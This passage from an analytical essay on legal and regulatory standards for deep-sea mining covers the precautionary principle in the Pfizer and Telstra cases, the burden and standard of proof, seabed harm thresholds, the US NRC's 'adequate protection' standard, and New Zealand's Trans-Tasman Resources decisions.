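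*Pfizer* is an imperfect guide to first licences. The EU Council was withdrawing an existing permission, so it had to justify the change, whereas a company seeking its first mining licence is asking the regulator to make a change.

### Antennas on a club roof

Telstra, an Australian telephone company, wanted to put two panel antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor mobile coverage. Residents feared that the radiation would harm their health, and Hornsby Council refused the application against its own officers' advice. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, which could decide the application afresh. The council relied mainly on objectors with no expertise. Bateman and Cashmere (2006), in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*, report that the court accepted expert evidence that the emissions "would not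 conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect".

The judge, Brian Preston, used the case to work out when the precautionary principle applies, and later restated and defended the test in a lecture. According to *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017), the principle applies only if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about that threat. If both conditions hold, the developer must show that the threat does not exist or is negligible. Otherwise, the decision-maker must assume that the damage will happen.

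The burden of proving safety did not shift to Telstra, because the emissions met the safety standard and nobody had produced evidence of a serious threat. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) records that the court granted consent subject to conditions.

Preston takes the minimum level of evidence from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer, who calls it "reasonable scientific plausibility". Speculation is not enough, but a purely theoretical risk can qualify if the hypothesis is rigorous and at least a minority of scientists support it. The worse the possible damage, the less certain the evidence has to be. Australian courts have disagreed about how likely the damage must be. A South Australian court took "threat" to mean a likelihood or probability, while the Supreme Court of Victoria accepted any risk that was not far-fetched or fanciful, even an extremely unlikely one.

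Under the uncertainty condition, the precautionary principle does not apply to relatively certain damage, and Preston regards measures against such damage as prevention. In deep-sea mining, the loss of the animals on the nodules is almost certain, but the drift of the plume is not. An official told only to check that a plan is "precautionary" could therefore spend years on the plume and have no duty to consider the loss of the animals. The Authority's draft avoids this by also requiring effective protection, but a statute that relied on the word "precautionary" alone might not.

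Jacqueline Peel, an environmental lawyer, objects that the plausibility requirement leaves out unexpected harms, the kind that prompted the principle. Preston replies that the principle refers to *scientific* certainty, and asks what anyone could do about implausible threats except prohibit development whenever somebody alleged one. That is a good answer for the antennas, because experts had assessed the emissions, but it is weaker for the deep seabed, where a threat may lack scientific support because nobody has looked for it. Peel's objection is a reason to require baseline surveys from every applicant, even if nobody has found signs of danger.

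A later Australian judgment may narrow the principle further. According to the law firm Maddocks, two judges suggested a third condition, that the decision must be a "postponement" of measures against environmental damage. An official who approves a mine could then argue in court that the approval postpones nothing, so the principle does not apply to it. Rio's wording about delay raises the same difficulty.

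### What the decisions have in common

| Decision | Trigger | Burden | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Disputes Chamber, 2011 | Insufficient evidence, but plausible indications of risk | Not assigned | Sponsoring state must take all appropriate measures |
| *Pfizer*, 2002 | Scientific indications of a real risk, after an assessment | Authority must show sufficient indications, not proof | Authority may ban the product |
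| *Telstra*, 2006 | Threat of serious or irreversible damage, plus considerable scientific uncertainty | Shifts to the developer once both conditions hold | Proportionate measures; unless disproved, the damage counts as certain |

Each decision requires some evidence of danger but not proof. A threshold of credible scientific support, even if many experts doubt the danger, would explain the results in both court cases. The Danish concerns about virginiamycin had that support, while the Cheltenham residents' fears did not. A competent oceanographer's forecast that a plume would spread into a protected zone would probably also meet this threshold, so deciding what triggers precaution is unlikely to be the hard part for seabed mining.

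None of the decisions makes refusal automatic. The European court allowed a ban without ordering one. Preston stresses that a developer who fails to disprove the threat may still get permission, because the decision-maker weighs the assumed damage against social and economic benefits and need not give the damage more weight. New Zealand's statute is firmer, requiring decision-makers to "favour caution" when information is poor.

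The decisions differ most over who bears the burden of proof. In *Telstra* the developer had nothing to disprove until there was evidence of a threat, and in *Pfizer* the authority had to point to evidence before it could act. But under a law that allows approval "only if" the regulator is satisfied, the applicant bears the burden from the start, even if nobody has shown any danger. Evidence of a threat then affects how much the applicant must prove.

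### The burden and the standard of proof

A law has to set a standard of proof as well as assign the burden of proof. The standard determines how strong the evidence must be. In an ordinary civil case the claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The word "burden" can mean a duty to persuade the court or lose, or something weaker. *Persuasive and evidentiary onuses in operation*, in the Australian legal journal Hearsay, quotes a judgment explaining that a shifting "onus" may be only a practical need to bring more evidence before the court draws an unwelcome inference. The *Telstra* judgment called its burden "evidentiary", but on the question of damage that burden has the effect of a duty to persuade, because the decision-maker must assume the damage if the developer's evidence falls short.

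Suppose the nodule application depends on whether the plume would do lasting harm to a protected zone next to the site. After surveys and modelling, the Commission's experts put the chance of such harm at 15 per cent. (The figure is invented, and real experts might decline to give one.) If objectors must prove that lasting harm is more likely than not, they fail and the company gets its approval. If the company must instead prove, to the same standard, that there would be no lasting harm, it still gets its approval, because the chance of no such harm is 85 per cent.

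If the company must show with more than 99 per cent confidence that there will be no lasting harm, it fails. Several years of data from full-scale mining might close the gap, but the company cannot mine at full scale without the licence. If every other applicant is in the same position, the law bans nodule mining in practice, though it contains no explicit ban.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the plan is safe, and *s* the standard of proof, which is at least one half. A company that bears the burden succeeds only if *p* is greater than *s*. If the objectors bear it, they must show that the probability of harm, 1 − *p*, is greater than *s*, so the company succeeds unless *p* is below 1 − *s*. Who bears the burden therefore changes the outcome only when *p* is between 1 − *s* and *s*. With a standard of one half, that happens only if the evidence is exactly balanced. With a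 standard of 0.99, it happens for any plan whose *p* is between 0.01 and 0.99, which probably includes nearly every plan a company would submit.

The Wingspread statement does not define the standard, so a reader can take it as a modest demand for evidence or as a near-total ban. Similarly, the bracketed "unable to determine" wording in the Authority's draft would put the burden of proof on the company but would not specify how sure the Commission must be to make a determination.

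### Proving a negative

A common objection to shifting the burden is that nobody can prove an activity will never cause harm. A company can show that its collector has done no lasting damage so far in the places scientists looked, but it cannot rule out future damage. If the law requires it to do so, every applicant fails. Peel made a related criticism of *Telstra*, arguing that the reversed burden suggests developers must prove the absence of risk.

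Preston replies that the developer only has to show that the risk is negligible, and may be able to go ahead with proportionate measures that reduce it. Like the European court, Preston rejects a zero-risk standard. New Zealand's Supreme Court took a similar view in a 2014 case involving a salmon company that proposed to adjust its operations as monitoring results came in. Makgill and colleagues report that the court expected an applicant to make a case strong enough to persuade the decision-maker, but not to anticipate and research every hypothesis.

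The reply is right about many engineering risks, because a company can show that a risk is small without showing that it is zero. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the pipe carrying nodules up to the ship leaks less than once in 1,000 hours on average. If the pipe leaked at exactly that rate, and leaks occurred at random, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of running for 3,000 hours without a leak. A leak-free run of that length is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower.

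Ecological harm is harder to test this way because nobody can run thousands of trials to see how often mining wipes out a species. The company would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as surveys showing that the same species lives well outside the mining area. If scientists have sampled too little of the surrounding seabed to know whether it does, the company might be unable to show even that the risk is acceptable. The obstacle would then be a shortage of data, which more surveys could reduce, rather than the impossibility of proving a negative.

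The objection does succeed against a law that forbids even small risks or effects. The Authority's draft comes close to this by banning effects outside the contract area. If negotiators keep the broader definition of an effect, a company could hardly prove compliance. If they choose the "material" version, the company could offer a plume forecast and the results of test mining, but the Commission would first have to decide how much sediment is material.

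## How much harm is too much

Deciding how much sediment is material means choosing a harm threshold, the level of harm or risk above which a regulator must refuse approval. Two regulators have tried to put numbers on an undefined threshold. The International Seabed Authority began work on numbers for "effective protection" in 2022 and has a draft report with few usable limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, have worked on "adequate protection" since 1954, and the resulting regulations fill volumes.

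### What the Authority's Council asked for

In November 2022, after a submission from Germany, the Authority's Council decided to develop binding limits on the environmental harm from mining. The limits were to include early-warning levels and the maximum harm that "can be considered acceptable". The Council gave the job to the Legal and Technical Commission, supported by a group of outside experts. The experts split the work by type of disturbance: toxic metals, cloudy water and settling sediment, and noise and light.

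Their draft report, the International Seabed Authority's *Development of environmental threshold values*, came out in August 2026. It covers only nodule mining, because nodule fields are the most uniform and best studied of the habitats that companies want to mine. The Authority invited comments until 2 November 2026, after which the Commission is to consider the report and make recommendations to the Council.

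The experts observe that mining does the most damage where the machine passes and less further away, so they divide the area into three zones. In the zone of high impact, roughly the mined strip and its edges, the damage is severe and possibly irreversible. In the zone of moderate impact, animals suffer stress and some may die, but the community should recover. In the zone of influence, instruments can still detect the disturbance, but any effect on animals is slight or undetectable.

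The boundary between two zones is an "ecological reference point", a measurable change in the ecosystem such as a certain percentage of animals showing ill effects. Scientists then try to link that change to something a company can monitor, such as the amount of sediment in the water.

This method maps harm, but a licensing test must also limit how much harm is allowed. The experts' model could map a mine's high-impact zone whether it covered 50 square kilometres or 5,000. To turn the map into a test, the Authority would have to add a rule that the report doesn't include, such as a maximum size for the high-impact zone or a ban on moderate impacts beyond a certain distance.

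### Two methods for metals

A nodule collector stirs up sediment rich in metals, and some of the metal dissolves. To base limits on biology, scientists would need to know what concentrations harm deep-sea animals. The experts concluded that there was too little evidence for this, as they found only three studies of how animals from abyssal plains respond to metals or disturbed particles. They therefore tried two interim methods and stressed that the resulting numbers were only illustrations.

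One method uses the water-quality guidelines of Australia and New Zealand. Toxicologists estimate the concentration of a contaminant that each of many species can tolerate and plot the results as a curve. They use the curve to find the concentration that should protect 95 per cent of species, the usual target, or 99 per cent, the target for places such as marine parks. For cobalt, the 95 per cent value is 1 microgram per litre and the 99 per cent value is 0.005, so the stricter target cuts the limit by a factor of 200. Toxicology cannot determine whether a nodule field deserves as much protection as a marine park or only as much as an ordinary stretch of coast.

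The guidelines are also poorly suited to the deep sea because they rely mostly on coastal species. A proposed revision would set the 99 per cent value for copper at 0.12 micrograms per litre. That is less than half the natural level at the sites the experts examined, so even undisturbed water there would exceed it.

The other method leaves toxicity aside and measures how unusual the water is. Scientists take repeated readings of a metal in undisturbed water, calculate the mean, and add a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much the readings normally vary:

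limit = mean + *n* × standard deviation

Suppose that a metal averages 10 nanograms per litre near the seabed, with a standard deviation of 2. The nodule company forecasts a concentration of 15 where its plume reaches the protected zone next door. (All these figures are invented.)

| Choice of *n* | Limit (nanograms per litre) | Forecast of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 1 × 2 = 12 | Over the limit |
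| 2 | 10 + 2 × 2 = 14 | Over the limit |
| 3 | 10 + 3 × 2 = 16 | Within the limit |

If the Commission had to reject any plan that exceeded the limit, the company would fail with *n* at 2 and pass with *n* at 3, although the forecast and the animals are the same.

The choice of *n* determines how often undisturbed water will exceed the limit. If natural readings follow a bell curve, this happens about 16 per cent of the time when *n* is 1, 2.3 per cent when it is 2, and 0.1 per cent when it is 3. A regulator could choose *n* to keep such false alarms rare, but that would not show how much metal a sea cucumber can tolerate. The experts accept that there is not yet a scientific basis for setting *n*. They took the values 1, 2 and 3 from an Australian port project, which had used them for cloudy coastal water. For some metals, the highest natural readings in their own data already exceed the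 limit at *n* = 3.

### What the collector test found

Measurements from a 2021 test show how much the two methods differ. The Belgian company GSR tested a nodule collector, Patania II, in the Belgian and German exploration areas of the Pacific. The two trials lasted about two days and removed the top few centimetres of sediment from at most 0.037 square kilometres. From only four plume samples, the experts reported that dissolved iron, manganese and cobalt rose to at most about 4 to 5 times background levels, while other metals generally stayed within the natural range. However, the highest readings they list are about 17 times the background average for manganese and 7 times for cobalt.

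The highest cobalt reading was about 0.006 micrograms per litre. The table below gives the experts' illustrative cobalt limits, in approximate micrograms per litre.

| Boundary | Water-quality method | Background method |
|---|---|---|
| Outer edge of the zone of influence | 0.005 (99% of species protected) | 0.0009 (*n* = 1) |
| Between influence and moderate impact | 150 (80% of species protected) | 0.0010 (*n* = 2) |
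| Between moderate and high impact | Not yet set | 0.0012 (*n* = 3) |

Under the water-quality method, the cobalt reading falls just inside the mildest zone, the zone of influence, where mining has little or no detectable effect on animals. Under the background method, the same reading is about five times the threshold for the most severe zone, the zone of high impact. The two methods' levels for the middle boundary differ by a factor of about 150,000.

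The baseline matters as much as the method. The draft gives the average natural level of iron as 0.064 micrograms per kilogram in one place, but its illustrative limits for iron imply an average of about 0.64, presumably because of a misplaced decimal point. The plume sample with the highest iron level exceeds all three limits if they are calculated from the lower figure, but none if they are calculated from the higher one.

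The experts disagreed about which method to use. Several preferred the background method because it relies on measurements from the nodule fields themselves. Others preferred the water-quality guidelines because they are one of the few internationally accepted ways to set limits on marine contaminants. Some wanted each mining project to derive its own limits from field observations and experiments.

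The background method seems more useful as an alarm than as a licensing limit. It can detect that mining has changed the water, and the experts suggest requiring a company that exceeds a limit to do more monitoring and biological testing. But a regulator who relied on this method alone to approve or refuse a mine could not show whether the metal would hurt anything.

The biological evidence on sediment is better. The experts commissioned an analysis of laboratory studies on deep-sea corals and sponges, which estimated that suspended sediment affects 5 per cent of the animals at 6 milligrams per litre and half of them at 53. Natural levels in the main Pacific nodule region are 0.02 to 0.03. The experts declined to adopt interim limits because the studies cover few kinds of animals and may not reproduce the exposure that mining would cause. More experiments would make both estimates more reliable,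 but somebody would still have to decide whether a limit should allow effects on 5 per cent of the animals or on half of them.

### The part that science cannot supply

The experts say openly that thresholds have to balance the harm society will accept, the precaution governments can justify, scientific robustness and what is practical at sea. The group's co-chairs had made the same point in July 2025 in a set of slides, the International Seabed Authority's *Development of environmental thresholds* (2025). They wrote that "the science alone cannot define the actions taken at these reference points" and that turning the points into thresholds also requires economic, societal and political considerations.

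The experts therefore addressed only the ecology. The Council had asked them for the maximum acceptable harm, and they in effect left that part of the question for the Council to answer. They were probably right, since the answer is a value judgment. But the draft mining regulations define effective protection partly in terms of environmental thresholds, so the definition will lack numbers until governments choose them.

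### How "adequate protection" acquired a working meaning

The US Atomic Energy Act also leaves its licensing standard undefined. Under section 182(a), the NRC may license a reactor only if it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public".

Regulations supply most of the content of "adequate protection". They limit the radiation dose that a plant may give members of the public and list the kinds of accident that its design must withstand. One regulation, a rule in Kaplow's sense, requires the emergency cooling system to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) if a large pipe breaks. The NRC presumes that a plant complying with its regulations provides adequate protection.

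The NRC uses case-by-case findings to deal with what its regulations miss. It examines each plant at its site before letting it operate, and can later decide that existing plants need something more. In 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan. The NRC then ordered every US plant to prepare to keep its fuel cool through a long loss of power. It treated these preparations as necessary for "adequate protection", so that standard required more of a plant in 2012 than in 2010, although its wording had not changed.

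### The 1986 safety goals

A plant can comply with every regulation and still leave some risk, and for decades no official document specified how much was acceptable. The NRC took up the question after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. In a policy statement of 1986 it set the goal that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individual members of the public. It then gave "significant" a number by comparing a plant with the other dangers of ordinary life:

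- For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within about ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

At the time, accidents killed about 5 Americans in 10,000 each year. The first limit is a thousandth of that, or 5 in 10 million a year. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 each year, so the second limit is 2 in a million a year. If 10,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, the second limit allows the plant to cause an average of one cancer death among them every 50 years.

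Engineers estimate risks this small by probabilistic risk assessment, because nobody can measure them by counting deaths around a plant. The method identifies the combinations of pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could lead to an accident, and adds up their probabilities. The NRC also uses a simpler benchmark, that the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core should be below about 1 in 10,000 a year. A hundred reactors at exactly that level would average about one case of core damage a century.

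The 0.1 per cent figure was a judgement rather than a scientific finding. The commissioners could have picked 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, much as the seabed experts could pick *n*. But their choice is easier to argue about because it refers to something that people care about and can understand without knowing how a reactor works, whereas an *n* of 2 means something only to a statistician.

The goals also do not define adequate protection. The NRC uses them to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and does not grant or refuse a licence simply because a plant meets or misses a goal. There is still no single number for adequate protection, only a large body of rules and decisions alongside some numerical targets.

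### Whether cost can make protection adequate

The Act also does not specify whether the NRC may call protection adequate because more of it would cost too much. Courts took up this question in a dispute over "backfits", changes the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. Under a 1985 rule, the NRC would generally order a backfit only if it substantially increased safety and the benefit justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act never lets the NRC consider cost in backfit decisions.

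The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted part of this argument in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It held that the Act creates two tiers of protection. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, then impose it on every plant, regardless of its owner's "pleas of poverty". The NRC may also order improvements beyond adequate protection, and for these it may weigh costs against benefits as strictly as it likes.

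The court struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC had interpreted it as letting the agency consider cost whenever it revised the meaning of adequate protection. One of the three judges agreed that the NRC should clarify the rule but declined to join the discussion of adequate protection, since the two sides did not dispute that part of the Act. In 1988 the NRC issued a new rule that excludes cost from "ensuring, defining, or redefining" adequate protection. The same court upheld the new rule in 1989 (summarised in Environmental Law Reporter, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, 1989).

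The D.C. Circuit also accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and called the phrase "not a self-defining concept". The NRC therefore has wide discretion over what adequate protection requires. Suppose a new filter would cost $50 million per plant and slightly reduce the radiation released in an accident. If the commissioners decide that adequate protection requires the filter, every plant must install it. If they decide that it goes beyond adequate protection, they may reject it as too expensive. The Act does not determine which category the filter belongs in, and a commissioner who thought it poor value could vote that it goes beyond adequate protection without mentioning cost.

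### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* allowed nine months for proposed rules and eighteen months, until November 2026, for final ones. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the words "adequate protection" remain in the Act. The reforms affect the regulations and procedures that determine what those words require in practice.

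The most disputed proposal concerns low doses of radiation. For about 50 years, US rules have combined fixed dose limits with a duty to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes the order's instruction to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, the scientific assumption that every additional dose adds a proportional risk of cancer. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA. It would keep the dose limits and require facilities to take stricter measures as workers' doses approached them, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). The proposal would replace a standard with rules, and in a speech about it the NRC contrasted its "determinate thresholds" with an open-ended expectation that exposure should always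 go lower.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind the no-threshold model while proposing to weaken the protections. The criticism is fair, because if every dose carries some risk, so does a dose just under the limit, and ALARA was the part of the rules that dealt with such doses. On the two-tier reading of the Act, however, ALARA probably belonged to the upper tier, because what is "reasonably achievable" depends partly on cost. If so, dropping it could make people less safe without lowering adequate protection in the legal sense.

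The NRC denies that it is lowering its safety standard and says the proposal keeps "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably achievable'*). But the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that one change would let a worker's dose reach twice the annual limit in some circumstances. Martinez, a practitioner quoted in the same article, likes the new approach but warns that calling something adequate does not make it adequate.

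Other reforms change who works out the details. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors. Campbell (2026) writes in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants using this route propose their own risk measures and targets, then show that their design meets them. The company now proposes what "safe enough" means for its reactor, though the NRC still has to accept the proposal. For older licensing routes, the NRC has proposed fixed thresholds for separating the accidents a plant must be designed to handle, known as its design basis, from those beyond it.

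The regulator is also changing. A rule published in November 2026 would limit the NRC's expert committee on reactor safety to the reviews that the NRC thinks the law requires. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. Since January 2025, the NRC's mission statement has also recognised the agency's role in enabling nuclear technology.

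That role is lawful, but it could create a conflict with the 1987 judgment. The D.C. Circuit adopted the reasoning of a 1973 decision about the Maine Yankee plant, which said that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". If commissioners called a design adequate because the country wants more reactors, they would be doing what the court forbade, though an outsider might find that hard to prove. So far, the reforms have not changed the statute or the ban on considering cost. They mainly affect the margin of safety above the legal minimum and how closely experts outside the NRC's staff check it.

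### Why the seabed standard is still empty

Operating experience partly explains why "adequate" has so much more content as a standard than "effective", though the words are about equally vague. American reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years, and each failed pump or valve has added to the data behind the risk assessments. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima exposed dangers that the regulations had not addressed. By contrast, nobody has mined nodules commercially, and the experts' evidence on metals in a collector's plume comes from four samples.

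The NRC also has a permanent technical staff and can order changes at plants that are already running. Its five commissioners decide by majority vote, so three are enough to settle on 0.1 per cent. The Authority's Council, by contrast, has 36 member states, meets for a few weeks a year, and needs consensus to adopt its mining regulations.

Repeated decisions also did much to clarify the NRC's standard. The NRC and its predecessor have licensed more than a hundred reactors. Each application raised questions that the regulations had not settled, and objectors took some of the answers to court, where the rule about cost became clear. The Authority has never decided an application to mine. The experts' report suggests that a history of regulation helps a lot in setting limits. The experts recommend following the scientific guidelines that regulators already have for the effect of noise on whales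 and dolphins, but they could offer little more than a starting point for light in the deep sea, where no regulator has set limits.

These three advantages may matter less than the kind of harm involved. The safety goals count human deaths, which nearly everyone wants to prevent, and official statistics provide a baseline. A similar rule for mining might let it add 0.1 per cent to the natural loss of deep-sea species, but nobody knows the natural rate, and people disagree about how much a species of deep-sea worm is worth. A well-funded Authority with a permanent staff would still face both problems.

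The nuclear regulator also had little experience when it started. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission allowed a company to start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, although the commission's advisory committee had doubts about the design's safety. Three unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court let construction continue. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was injured. Part of the meaning of "adequate protection" thus comes from licences that officials granted before they knew much about the risks.

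The Authority may also have to allow the first mines before it sets its thresholds, because those mines would provide the best data for setting them. The owners of Fermi 1 repaired the reactor and later closed it permanently. If the first nodule mines do more harm than expected, the Authority can stop them, but the nodules already removed will take millions of years to grow back.

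## Do the words decide the outcome?

If the words of an undefined test decide the outcome, officials who apply them to the same evidence should usually reach the same decision. The International Seabed Authority has never decided a mining application, so it offers no examples. New Zealand panels have considered seabed mines four times since 2014, three times under a law that requires officials to "favour caution and environmental protection" when information is uncertain. US officials are considering an application for what could be the first commercial nodule mine, under a 1980 law with a different undefined test.

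### New Zealand's duty to favour caution

The Exclusive Economic Zone and Continental Shelf (Environmental Effects) Act 2012 covers New Zealand's waters from 12 to 200 nautical miles offshore. A company that wants to mine there needs consent from the country's Environmental Protection Authority (EPA), which appoints a committee to decide. The Act lists about a dozen factors for the committee to consider, from the protection of rare ecosystems to the economic benefit to New Zealand, and does not rank them.

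The committee must use the best information available "without unreasonable cost, effort, or time". If that information is uncertain or inadequate, it must favour caution. This threshold is lower than Rio's, because the Act does not require a threat of serious or irreversible damage. But "favour" only expresses a preference, so a committee can favour caution and still approve a mine.

New Zealand's Parliament rejected an amendment that would have replaced "caution" with "the precautionary approach". Justice Ellen France wrote in *Trans-Tasman Resources Limited v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board* (Supreme Court, 2021) that the choice was deliberate and reflected uncertainty about what the precautionary principle means in international law. The EPA committee's lawyers had doubted that the two terms differed much in practice.

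### The refusals of 2014 and 2015

In November 2013 Trans-Tasman Resources applied to mine iron sand in the South Taranaki Bight, off the west coast of New Zealand's North Island. A machine would suck up sand from the seabed, and a ship would extract the iron ore and return the rest to the sea. In June 2014 an EPA committee refused the application. It considered the proposal premature because the company did not yet understand the mine's effects well enough. The committee was also unsure how much New Zealand would gain beyond royalties and taxes.

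Chatham Rock Phosphate wanted to mine lumps of phosphate rock, a raw material for fertiliser, from the Chatham Rise, an undersea ridge east of the South Island. A committee refused permission in February 2015, mainly because of harm it was fairly sure mining would cause. It found that mining would do significant and permanent damage to life on the seabed, including protected corals, and that no conditions could reduce the damage enough. It expected only a modest economic benefit. The duty to favour caution probably mattered less here than in the Trans-Tasman case, because a committee that expects severe damage can refuse without a rule about uncertainty.

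At that time, a committee that was likely to refuse an activity out of caution first had to consider "adaptive management", which means letting the activity start and changing its limits as monitoring results come in. Neither committee thought this would make the mine acceptable.

The EPA approved oil and gas drilling off Taranaki in the same period and under the same wording, so the duty did not amount to a ban on offshore industry. Officials knew much more about the effects of drilling than about those of seabed mining, which may explain the different outcomes.

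### The 2017 approval

After further studies, Trans-Tasman Resources applied again in August 2016 for 35-year consents to mine 66 square kilometres of seabed, 22 to 36 kilometres offshore. It would dig up as much as 50 million tonnes a year, keep about a tenth as iron ore concentrate and discharge the rest, about 45 million tonnes, back into the sea.

The law had become stricter since the first refusal. From October 2015 the Act had an additional purpose, "to protect the environment from pollution" by regulating or prohibiting harmful discharges. It also barred adaptive management for discharge consents. The new committee still approved the project in August 2017. Its four members split two against two after 22 days of hearings, and the chair used a casting vote in favour.

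The new studies, the new committee members or both may explain the change from refusal to approval, but weaker wording cannot. The split within the 2017 committee is easier to interpret, because all four members applied the same words to the same evidence. The duty to favour caution did not settle their disagreement about recovery after mining. The two in favour accepted that sediment would severely affect seabed life for two or three kilometres around the mine, but expected the effects to end when mining stopped or within a reasonable time afterwards. The other two considered the recovery of some ecological and cultural values "extremely uncertain".

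The rule for ties then determined the result, because the project would have failed on the same votes if a tie had counted as a refusal. Justice Glazebrook of the Supreme Court was later uneasy about the use of a casting vote to approve a project under a law that requires caution, though she agreed that it was legal. A legislature that wants caution could get more of it by making ties count as refusals than by adding another sentence about precaution.

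### What the courts required

Environmental groups, fishing companies and Māori tribal organisations challenged the approval. In August 2018 the High Court quashed it solely because the consents relied on adaptive management. The Court of Appeal upheld that result in April 2020 for other reasons. On 30 September 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the company's appeal.

All five judges found that the committee had not favoured caution. The committee had little information about the seabirds and marine mammals in the area, which include critically endangered dolphins. It responded by requiring the company to cause no adverse effects on certain species "at a population level", without saying what that meant. Justice Ellen France pointed out that nobody could know whether the death of one Hector's dolphin, or of ten, would breach the condition.

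The company was to monitor the area for two years before mining and then write plans for protecting the animals. If the EPA did not decide within 30 working days whether the environmental monitoring plan met the conditions, the plan would count as certified. Three judges objected that this arrangement postponed basic questions until after the public hearing, when opponents could no longer argue about the answers. The other two thought the draft plans in the company's application gave the public enough to comment on.

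The ruling is good evidence that the words have some force. The judges disagreed about how the Act worked, but all concluded that this approval broke it. They ruled out approval when the committee knew too little to tell whether its conditions would work. They did not decide that the mine was too harmful to approve. Four of the five sent the application back so that the company could try to persuade the EPA with better evidence. Justice Glazebrook would not have sent it back, because the existing evidence could not support consent.

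### Material harm

The Act does not specify how much pollution is compatible with protecting the environment. The Court of Appeal took the purpose to be protection from "material harm", a phrase that does not appear in the purpose clause. Three of the five Supreme Court judges adopted it and set out how a committee must use it to decide a discharge application:

1. The committee asks whether it is satisfied that the discharge will cause no material harm. If so, it goes straight to step 3.
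2. If not, it asks whether conditions would avoid the material harm, reduce it until it is no longer material, or repair it within a reasonable time. If the committee is not satisfied that they would, it must refuse.
3. The committee weighs all the factors in the Act, including economic benefit, and decides whether to grant consent.

The majority called this an environmental "bottom line". An application that fails step 2 never reaches the weighing in step 3, however much money the mine would earn. Because the committee must be "satisfied", the applicant bears the burden of proof.

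The judges disagreed about both the bottom line and the role of economics.

| Judges | If conditions cannot prevent or repair material harm | Economic benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Glazebrook and Williams | The committee must refuse | Counts in step 3, and slightly in deciding how long repair may take |
| Winkelmann | The committee must refuse | Counts in step 3, but never in deciding whether harm is material |
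| William Young and Ellen France | The committee may still approve after weighing all the factors | Counts throughout, although the Act may tilt the balance towards the environment |

The Supreme Court of New Zealand divided three to two over a question that could decide a real application, although all five judges were reading the same sentence. If a mine would earn a billion dollars a year but do unavoidable material harm to one small reef, the majority's test would require the committee to refuse it, while the two dissenters on this point would let the committee approve it. Glazebrook thought the narrower disagreement with Chief Justice Winkelmann would make no practical difference.

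The majority left the meaning of "material" to the committee, which must consider the type of harm, its size, the area it covers and how long it lasts. Glazebrook added an important instruction about how to measure how long harm lasts. The 2017 committee had used a scale that counted recovery from the end of mining. If a mine smothered a reef for 35 years and the reef recovered five years later, the recovery time on that scale would be five years. On Glazebrook's approach, which includes the years of mining, the harm lasted 40 years and is much harder to call immaterial.

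This gives the test more content than it had in 2017, but a committee still has room to reach the result it prefers. It cannot use a project's value to justify approving unrepaired material harm, but it could decide that the harm is not material. Commissioners at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have similar discretion when they decide whether a safety measure belongs to "adequate protection", a category in which they cannot consider cost. In both systems, the courts control the consequences of a classification much more closely than the classification itself.

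### The fast-track application

Trans-Tasman Resources withdrew from the EPA's reconsideration in 2024 and applied under the new Fast-track Approvals Act, whose purpose is to help deliver projects with significant regional or national benefits. Panels must give that purpose the greatest weight, but can refuse a project if its harm is out of proportion to its benefits. The company argued that the seabed also held vanadium, a metal used in steel and batteries, which could add NZ$1 billion a year to the economy.

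A panel issued a draft refusal on 5 February 2026, according to RNZ's *Fast track panel declines Taranaki seabed mining over risk to marine life* (2026). *TTR Iron Sands Fast Track Application declined* (2026), on the law firm site maritimelaw.co.nz, reports that the panel counted at least 12 threatened species in the area and found a "credible risk of serious harm", particularly from noise, sediment and cumulative effects. The panel did not think the company could reliably avoid these risks for the most vulnerable species.

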